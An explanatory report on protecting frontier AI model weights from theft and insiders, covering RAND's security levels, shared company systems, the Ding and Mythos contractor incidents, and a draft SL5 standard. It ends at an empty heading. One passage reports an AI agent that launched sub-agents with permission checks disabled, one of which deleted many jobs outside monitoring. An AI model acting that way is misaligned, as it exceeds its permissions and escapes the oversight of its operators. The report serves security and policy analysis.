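# Company-wide security of AI model weights and insider risk: what approval of individual models can and cannot require

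## What are model weights, insider threats and model approvals?

Model weights, which EU texts call parameters, are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses them to calculate its replies. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, therefore keep many of their weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Lawmakers have begun to write rules about how companies should guard those weights. Many of these rules apply to individual models, but the staff, networks and data centres that protect the weights generally serve all of a company's models.

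### What a thief gets

Weights are the product of the computing, data and engineering that make AI development expensive. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation whose five-step scale of protection later work on the subject has adopted, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the computing to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is its layout before training. RAND estimated that running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them.

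When a customer uses a model online, software on the developer's servers can screen and log the request, block the reply or close the account. A stolen copy of the weights comes without this software. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, warned that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add that whoever holds the stolen copy could use it for their own AI research or misuse it on a large scale.

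The developer also cannot recall a copy. It can shut down its own online service, but it cannot disable a file on somebody else's disk, and the new holder can copy that file again. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A developer who publishes weights on purpose gives up control in the same way, so there is no point in guarding particular copies of an open model. The security problem concerns unreleased weights, including those of models sold only as an online service.

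### One model, many copies

A company holds many versions and copies of what a law calls "the model". Engineers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. Researchers then adapt some versions for experiments. The company loads the finished weights onto many machines at once to answer customers. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public online service, and installations that a separate organisation runs for itself. In May 2025 Thiergart added researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move weights back into the data centres.

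Some of these copies are more dangerous than the product on sale. Developers make "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, partly to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. Delaney and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots alongside the standard model during its training, and used one in a trial of how much the model could help people with virology protocols. A thief who took that snapshot would not need to train it to stop refusing requests.

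Copies also exist well before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it on April 7. A security duty that begins on the day of release would not have covered either period, and it would never cover a model that the company doesn't release.

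Extra copies of model weights make theft easier because a thief needs only the least secure one. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding a less secure copy. For the same reason, RAND treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

### Outsiders, insiders and borrowed accounts

An insider already has legitimate access, while an outside attacker has to break in, for example through a flaw in the company's software, a supplier's equipment or the door of the building. Delaney and colleagues use the term "insider" for employees and contractors with privileged access who misuse, steal or maliciously alter models, sometimes together with a foreign government or a criminal group. Many security texts also count carelessness, such as an engineer leaving a copy of a model on an unprotected machine. Thiergart's example of a deliberate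 insider was a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

A compromised account combines outsider and insider threats. The attacker is an outsider who has tricked an employee into giving up a password or has taken over an employee's laptop, and the company's logs then show what looks like that employee's normal work. Other methods on RAND's list further blur the line between outsiders and insiders: bribery, extortion, and "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets its own person hired. Measures that limit what a disloyal employee can do also limit what an outsider can do with that employee's account.

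RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts disagreed widely about the more exotic attacks, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved serious effort. Only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats, so the interviews are better evidence of what worried people in the industry than of how often insider thefts happen. Recent texts also count AI models as possible insiders. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, extends insider threats to theft or sabotage "carried out by models".

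Companies have two main defences, access control and insider threat programmes, which are easily confused. Access control is the rules and technology that determine who or what may read, copy or change something. An insider threat programme is an organisation's standing arrangement for vetting, training, monitoring and investigating people with sensitive access. RAND lists access control under the security of the weights and insider threat programmes under the security of personnel.

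The reporting scheme that Delaney and colleagues propose helps explain the division. They ask whether an insider would have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Access controls, logs and counts of who holds which permissions are evidence about opportunity. Vetting procedures and records of past security violations are evidence about motive. Suppose a company lets twenty engineers access the weights of its newest model, and only when a second person agrees. A regulator could write that restriction into a rule about that one model. Whether one of the engineers has run into debt or been approached by a foreign intelligence service is a matter for the insider threat programme, because it affects the risk to every model that engineer works on.

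### Approving a model and licensing a company

Model approval is permission, or a condition of permission, to train, sell or use one model. A company licence permits an organisation to carry on a kind of business, and it can depend on how the organisation runs itself.

Model approval is like a restaurant inspector tasting each dish and deciding whether it may go on the menu. Company-wide security rules are more like a hygiene licence, which covers the fridges, the cleaning and the people who handle the food, whatever they cook. A warm fridge spoils every dish, including those the inspector approved last month. But the inspector could also require the owner to repair the fridge before tasting any more dishes.

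Most of the rules at issue here are model conditions rather than approvals in the strict sense. A model condition is a legal duty that one particular model triggers and that the developer reports on for that model, whether or not a regulator's approval is required. A company that has signed the EU code must justify in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe its security measures. In the United States, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's published policy on its safeguards) and incident reports. Delaney and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws require a developer to follow its own plan but set no minimum standard for the plan's contents.

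### Does any government require approval before release?

Neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are based, has a general law requiring a regulator to approve each frontier model before release. But both governments do require some of these models to pass certain checks.

China's scheme is the more formal. Public-facing generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by the consultancy AppInChina. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator can take down services that have not filed. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026, and AppInChina reports 988 by the end of June. The scheme covers too many services to be a special test for frontier models. Because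 it applies to services that could influence the public, it does not cover a model that a company uses only in-house, however capable.

Since October 16, 2026, China has required advance registration for some technology transfers, a rule that concerns the weights more directly. Wider export controls remain a draft, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reported. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to Chinese state media, which said that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The draft controls would not restrict overseas use through websites and apps. Chinese officials thus distinguish between using a model and possessing it, the same distinction that makes theft of weights so serious, but these rules govern transfers that the company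 itself chooses to make.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, Trump could not have imposed such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

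On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in effect the whole public lost access. The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026). On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

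Adam Conner recounts this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, similarly argues that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. 高 (2026) reported Ji's assessment in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and added that the framework covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download.

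OpenAI's launch is the stronger evidence for these critics, because the company explained why it held the model back. The consequences for a developer that declined are still unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August without releasing it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. American developers of closed frontier models seem to face something close to approval in practice, though no statute requires it. Congress may pass one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting such a power.

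Even a firm approval requirement would not determine how well a company guards its weights. Under the June order, the government's benchmark measures a model's hacking abilities. The order mentions insider risk only in the terms on which developers give the government access. Officials could therefore learn in detail what a model can do without learning how many people at the company can copy it. They could, however, use their power over the model's release to ask the company for that information.

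## Why does the security of one model depend on the whole company?

A developer's newest model usually runs alongside its older ones, with the same login page and administrators. Someone who wants to steal the new model's weights can start with any system or person connected to them, including many that have nothing to do with the model itself.

### What the models share

An engineer who wants to test a new model first signs in through the company's identity system. This system checks the engineer's password and security key and passes a list of permissions to the other systems. An attacker who controls the identity system can grant permissions for any model the company owns.

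The engineer next fetches a checkpoint from storage. The company may keep several models' weights in one cloud storage account, in separate folders with separate permissions, but a wrong setting on the account can expose every folder. The checkpoint then goes to a computing cluster, a large group of chips that the company divides among training runs, experiments and serving customers.

Mistakes can spread across a cluster. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about a document from Anthropic, describes how an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because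 the company's monitoring did not cover the agents and it learned of them only through the deletion.

Models also share code. The same program may load the weights of every model that a company serves, so a malicious change to it would affect all of them. Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models, like the employees who use them, often have access to training systems, security controls and weights. One model can therefore provide access to another, or corrupt the training of its successors.

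Some administrators can override nearly every restriction, because someone has to repair the identity system or storage when it fails. Offices contain laptops and screens from many projects. Outside vendors supply computing, software and people who rate the models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it is adding computing from providers whose security is uneven. Hiring also matters for every model, because a company may vet someone for one project and later move them to another.

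The August report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, and most of them apply to accounts, devices and networks. They include hardware security keys, a list of approved software, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and central monitoring. Two-person approval for access to weights is probably the easiest of the ten to set separately for each model. Anthropic discusses its security controls in these periodic risk reports, while the system cards it publishes with each new model focus on what the model can do.

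### The weakest-link rule

A model is only as safe as the weakest system or person with a path to it. An attacker might use a stolen laptop to get into an engineer's account, and from there reach the storage and copy the weights. Security specialists use "lateral movement" for the middle steps, in which an attacker who is already inside goes from one system to the next. Anthropic describes more than 100 controls that cover the whole path, from entry through lateral movement to the extraction of data.

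Each barrier added to a single path lowers an attacker's chance of getting through. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over an engineer's account and a 10% chance of getting a second person to approve a copy of the weights. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 1% chance of doing both.

Additional paths work in the attacker's favour, because the attacker needs only one. If the chances of theft along the separate paths are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and they are independent, the chance that at least one path succeeds is:

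1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The combined risk can never be lower than the largest single risk. A company that guards nine paths perfectly and leaves a 5% risk on the tenth still has a 5% risk. The rule that security depends on the weakest path is a simplification, since attackers don't always find that path, and fixing it leaves the risk from the others. The formula allows for both points.

Shared systems add paths and also weaken barriers that look independent. If both people in the two-person approval sign in through the same identity system, an attacker who controls that system can request the copy as the engineer and approve it as the colleague, so the 1% figure no longer holds against that attacker.

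### A company with four models

Imagine a company with four models. The first is a product it sells online. The second is a stronger internal model that helps the company's own researchers. The third is an old model, weaker than models anyone can download. The fourth is a helpful-only copy of the product, without its safeguards.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has four models, and each year there is a 2% chance that a thief gets in through shared systems and takes them all. Each model also faces an independent 1% chance of theft through systems that serve it alone. The chance that neither kind of theft happens to a given model in a year is 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.02%, so its yearly risk of theft is 2.98%.

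| Change | Risk to the product | Risk to each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| Halve the product's own-path risk, from 1% to 0.5% | 2.49% | 2.98% |
| Halve the shared risk, from 2% to 1% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

Halving the shared risk helps the product more than halving its own-path risk, and it also helps the other three models. The greater benefit to the product depends on the chosen figures. If the shared risk were 1% and the own-path risk 2%, the product would gain more from work on its own systems. The company would still gain more from work on the shared systems, because that would reduce the risk to all four models.

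Even if the company perfectly protected the product's own systems, the product would still face the 2% risk from shared systems. Shared systems also make the company much more likely to lose all four models in the same year. The chance of that is about 2%, whereas it would be below one in a million if each model faced an independent risk of 2.98%.

A thief who takes the helpful-only copy also gets the product's abilities, so the calculation has to include the paths to both copies. The risk is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 3.95%. A rule that covered only the servers that answer customers would miss the helpful-only copy's own path. Anthropic has a comparable pair on the market. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, though Fable 5 has broader blocking filters. A regulator might count them as two models, even though a thief who stole one file would have the weights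 of both.

Theft of the old model would do little harm, since the thief could download a better one. Lawmakers have a good reason to leave it out of a rule about dangerous models. But if its neglected server still holds a working password for the shared storage, a thief who breaks into that server could reach every other model. The old model's 1% risk would then raise the product's risk from 2.98% to 3.95%, even before counting the helpful-only copy. The company could prevent this by cancelling one password, if somebody checks the old server.

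The internal model may be the most attractive target, but Delaney and colleagues think it would probably be no easier for outsiders to steal than a model on public sale, and possibly harder. If its own-path risk were only 0.5%, its total risk would be 2.49%, with about four-fifths coming from the shared systems. As a company improves the protection of a model's own systems, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the shared ones.

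### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented insider case at a leading AI company involves Linwei Ding, evidently the engineer in Thiergart's example. Ding joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer.

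The case concerned trade secrets, not model weights. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Google uses this technology to train and run large models in general, so a security condition on any single model could easily have failed to cover the documents.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Insider threat programmes exist to find warning signs like these, which a log of who opened one model's weights would not have recorded.

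In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, but upheld the trade-secret counts. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

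Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description counted in favour of Ding, the former engineer, on the espionage charges, but it is hardly reassuring about security, because a disorganised insider copied documents for about eleven months and still had them when he prepared to leave.

Ding may not have been able to take weights the same way, because weights are much larger than documents, which gives defenders an advantage. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, while a few megabytes of text would take seconds. A limit that protects weights well may therefore do almost nothing to protect related documents.

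### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose staff write and rate training examples, gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that they used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and included Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks.

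Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April, contained the problem within 90 minutes, and closed the access path the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks. An API key lets someone use a model but not copy it, so this was a much smaller loss than theft of the weights. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried most about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of the first. Distillation can pass on some abilities without the weights.

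The weak point was a vendor's platform that gave access to several models, so a review of Mythos Preview's own servers might have found nothing wrong. A second failure, on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, illustrates the same problem on a larger scale. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the log of flagged conversations. During that time, about 50,000 people vetted by the vendors, not by Anthropic, had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the stored transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

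This second failure shows that company-wide reporting can find such gaps only if the writers know which systems to include. Anthropic published a risk report covering the whole company in February 2026, while the filters were off. It has since acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

An earlier article in The Next Web, drawing on Bloomberg, gives another account of unauthorised access from the same month. It says a private Discord group guessed the web address of Mythos Preview and gained access on the day the model was announced. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group used knowledge from a data breach and may have reached several Anthropic models. Both this account and the August report involve vendors, but they differ on how people got in, and it is unclear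 whether they describe the same incident.

### Techniques that belong to no single model

The methods that produce a model's weights are harder to contain than the weights themselves, which are files a company can count and lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examined how developers could protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after its main training, and run it more efficiently.

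Such techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing that a developer needs. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief immediate use of one model, but a thief with enough chips, data and skilled engineers can apply a stolen technique to each new model.

The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. An adversary that had learned the method before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though the method alone would not have given it a working model.

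A training method can exist at once as code, as an internal document and in its inventors' memories. Someone could steal the code, copy the document or draw the idea out of a researcher in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore do not match each type of insight with its own security measure. They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

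Information about models also reaches departments that never handle weights. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) found drafts about an unreleased Anthropic model in an unsecured data store. The drafts had leaked through a system for publishing blog posts. Anthropic said they were early drafts of content for publication and did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems. They revealed the model's existence and some claims about its abilities, which is far less than a training method.

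The RAND study identifies 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights, in nine categories, and describes five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. The first two levels consist mainly of basic security and common industry practice. The third adds formal classification of information, insider threat programmes, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

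These levels build on RAND's scale for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A company may still aim for different levels, for instance level four for weights and level two for insights.

The findings rest on the judgement of 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. The experts rated human sources, such as a careless conversation at a conference, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. These ratings are informed opinion rather than a count of actual leaks. The study takes no position on which techniques companies should keep secret, and some may do more good if researchers publish them.

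If a law required a company to protect "the techniques used to train this model", the company would have to protect the same notes, messages and people again for every other model that uses those techniques.

### How far separate compartments help

Companies can reduce these connections by dividing their systems into compartments, each with its own storage, network, accounts and list of authorised staff. An attacker who enters one compartment then has to break into the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the use of such compartments the central organising principle for protecting insights, and network segmentation is one of the ten controls that Anthropic lists for its weights.

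The contractor incident offers some support for the approach. The contractors entered through a vendor's environment and did not reach the weights or the core networks from there. Models within that environment were less well separated from each other, since one key gave the contractors access to models outside their assigned work.

In the four-model example, suppose that just as many thieves break in through the shared systems, but compartments confine half of them to one model each. If those thieves reach a model at random, the chance of losing all four models at once falls from 2% to about 1%, and the risk to each model falls from 2.98% to about 2.24%. If they always reach the internal model, however, its risk stays at about 3% and only the other three models benefit. To lower the internal model's risk, the company would also have to make its compartment harder to enter.

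Compartments slow research, because researchers make progress by comparing results and reusing one another's code. They also leave the company with more systems to maintain and check. The most secure levels in the RAND study would change how a company operates, and some of their measures might need government help and years of preparation. A company that keeps its weights in a few closely watched places has fewer copies to guard, but a break-in there can expose more models.

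Some connections are difficult to remove, however much a company spends. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. To isolate that model from the others, Anthropic would have to stop using it for much of this work or have people check its code very closely. Somebody must also decide who may enter each compartment, and an attacker who controls that person's account may be able to enter them all.

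Monitoring works better when it covers all projects together, because an employee who takes a little from each of several projects may look harmless in any one project's logs. Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. Such a system can reveal patterns that separate teams would miss, but it is also another shared system the company has to protect.

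At the extreme, a company could give one model its own building, login system, administrators and suppliers, with staff who work on nothing else. A duty that applied only to that model could then cover nearly every path to its weights. But this would be close to building a second company, and any researchers who transferred there would still know the techniques they had learned in their old jobs.

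## What do the proposed security levels require, and where do companies stand?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, provides the usual scale for the security of model weights. Each of its five levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the strongest attacker that a company's defences could probably stop. A group of security specialists has since drafted a standard for SL5, and in December 2026 the press reported where OpenAI and Anthropic fall on the scale.

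### How RAND built the scale

RAND first divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. The weakest is one person with limited training who spends several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is the equivalent of 1,000 specialists who work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's spying infrastructure. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can.

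The researchers drew their 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, from published work and their interviews, and sorted them into nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen passwords. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the bribery or coercion of staff. The researchers found a real case for most of the methods. For instance, attackers posing as overnight janitors once put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. A method with no public case could still go on the list if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said they knew of secret cases.

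Experts next estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic security. The scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20%, to 5, a chance above 80%. Bribing or persuading an employee scored 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for the middle class, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and 5 for the most capable states. Getting one's own candidate hired, which is harder, scored 1 for criminal syndicates, 3 for a routine operation by a leading intelligence service, and 5 for a state's top-priority operation.

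RAND used these scores to help decide where each protective measure belongs. A measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it counters. For example, experts gave criminal syndicates 1 and intelligence services 3 for using an investor's stake in the company to press for access, and the vetting of investors appears at level 4. The researchers also revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, so the levels do not follow from the scores alone.

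### What each level asks for

The table lists the type of attacker that each level should probably stop, with some typical measures for staff, access and sites. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Security training for new staff; a second login step for sensitive accounts; a log of access to the weights |
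| SL2 | A capable professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Hardware security keys; weights on servers only, never on laptops; a log of visitors to data centres |
| SL3 | Ten experienced criminals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Background checks on all staff; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; frequent searches of the premises for intruders |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service, with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Reliability checks on people with direct access to weights; a ban on phones near protected systems; vetting of investors |
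| SL5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; armed guards; no one alone with the system; personal protection for executives |

For insider risk, the important step is from level 2 to level 3. RAND left insiders out of the threats that level 2 should stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At level 3, the company needs an insider threat programme that checks every employee's background, rescreens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months, and teaches staff what to report. RAND cites a U.S. Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

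Level 3 also limits how many people can reach the weights. RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should run their own code on the weights through a channel with capped output, no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. Many common research tools would fail these rules because they give the user full access to the weights. The company's security team should also have at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger.

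At level 4, the security team can veto decisions about products and offices, even when the veto costs the company money. People with direct access to the weights go through a programme similar to the one the US uses to check the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons. Hardware limits how much data can leave the protected systems, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to extract. But a thief may need only a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would take at most two years to extract.

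In 2024 RAND considered level 5 out of reach. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, including tamper-proof devices that would run a model without ever releasing its weights. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

### How many of the measures fit one model?

RAND's summary tables list 164 security measures, if each labelled item counts once and lines that repeat earlier levels are excluded. RAND did not separate the measures that a company could confine to one model from those that involve the whole organisation, but the tables make it possible to count each kind.

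The tables list 59 of the 164 measures under "Weight Security" and "AI Model Resilience", and these mostly concern a model's weights and where they are stored. The other 105, or 64%, come under headings such as personnel, the company network and the capacity of the security team.

The headings are only a rough guide, so a second sort classifies each measure by whether a company could carry it out for just one model's weights, and the devices and people with access to them, while leaving everything else unchanged. This test leans towards counting measures as model-specific. It reclassifies 25 measures as model-specific, many of them tests, since a company can hire attackers to try to steal one particular model. It reclassifies four as organisation-wide, such as the search of the company's whole network for stray copies. That leaves 84 measures, or 51%, that a company can carry out only across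 the whole organisation.

| Level | Measures added | Organisation-wide, by RAND's headings | Organisation-wide, by the generous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 26 | 21 | 19 |
| SL2 | 40 | 30 | 29 |
| SL3 | 40 | 21 | 16 |
| SL4 | 41 | 27 | 16 |
| SL5 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 164 | 105 (64%) | 84 (51%) |

Even by the generous test, only the organisation can carry out 10 of the 13 personnel measures and 16 of the 22 on access and accounts, compared with 3 of the 16 on physical security. A company can use guards, locks and searches to protect the building that holds one model's weights, but it can't sensibly set a password policy or run background checks on all its staff for just one model.

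The higher levels add fewer organisation-wide measures, because much of what they add is isolation around the weights. But each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. To reach level 3, a company must carry out 106 measures, of which 64 (60%) are organisation-wide by the generous test.

These counts are only a rough guide to where security work is needed, because they give a screen lock the same weight as a vetting programme, and another reader would classify some borderline measures differently. A measure that a company could confine to one model may also be far too expensive to run that way, as a separate guarded data centre for each model would be. The counts also don't determine what a law can demand, since a rule about one model might still require its developer to vet the whole staff.

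### A draft standard for level 5

RAND described its lists as information for security teams and warned against treating them as a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from the AI companies. The contributors acknowledged in the draft include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head of information security, though this does not imply that either endorses the whole text.

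The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks that each organisation fills in. An overlay fills them in for a particular purpose and adds guidance. For example, one entry restricts who may enter a facility without an escort and lets the organisation choose the condition, such as a security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues fill the blank with the highest of their own five clearance levels. They also require two authorised people to be present at all times and a constant escort for everyone else, including suppliers' staff. A company that already follows the catalogue can see from the overlay what level 5 would change.

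The rules for buildings come from those for the rooms where American agencies handle their most closely guarded secrets. Anything with a network path to the protected information must sit inside a "Red Zone", a closed shell with radio shielding and soundproof walls, normally without windows, which people enter one at a time through paired doors. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside. They cover data centres and also any office where researchers log in to the protected network, so those researchers would need either the highest clearance or an escort all day.

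The protected network has no connection to the outside world, and the weights are isolated further inside it, in "Weight Enclaves". A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network connection to any other enclave. Large amounts of data have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company might therefore be unable to spread one training run across several sites.

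The draft also calls for AI chips that block the host computer's access to their memory, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. In an ordinary server, the host can read much of what its AI chips are doing, so an attacker who controls the host may be able to reach the weights. Current products do not fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor for some of this protection, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips can withstand a physical attack.

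Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company assign every position one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. The company also interviews people in the two highest levels and their references. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, some restrictions continue after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An insider threat programme brings together the security, legal and personnel departments and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

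The drafters think this is as close as a private company can get to government vetting, and they doubt it is close enough. A company can't search government records the way a security agency can. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how it monitors staff. The draft leaves open whether level 5 would need government contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. It also lets the company's own security chief certify the buildings, but lists as an open question whether self-certification gives any real assurance.

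Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead. A chip maker must include security features before it sends a chip design to the factory, so a customer who asks later has to wait for another generation. Constructing shielded buildings and training vetting staff also take years. The Task Force wants companies to build this capacity early so that they could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

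The decision to switch depends on particular models. Level 5 protects "covered models", meaning frontier models that pass a capability threshold the company sets itself. Less risky models can stay outside the enclaves. But a single covered model in effect triggers duties across the whole company. The company assigns a sensitivity level to every position, including those that don't involve model weights, and checks its suppliers and their subcontractors. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model.

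On paper, this design lets the two work together, but it has two weaknesses. A company that chooses its own threshold can set it so high that no model ever reaches it. The trigger may also come too late. If a company learns from tests of a finished model that it needs level 5, and has no suitable building or chips, it faces years of work to protect a model that already exists. The trigger works only if the company starts preparing before it trains the model.

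### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

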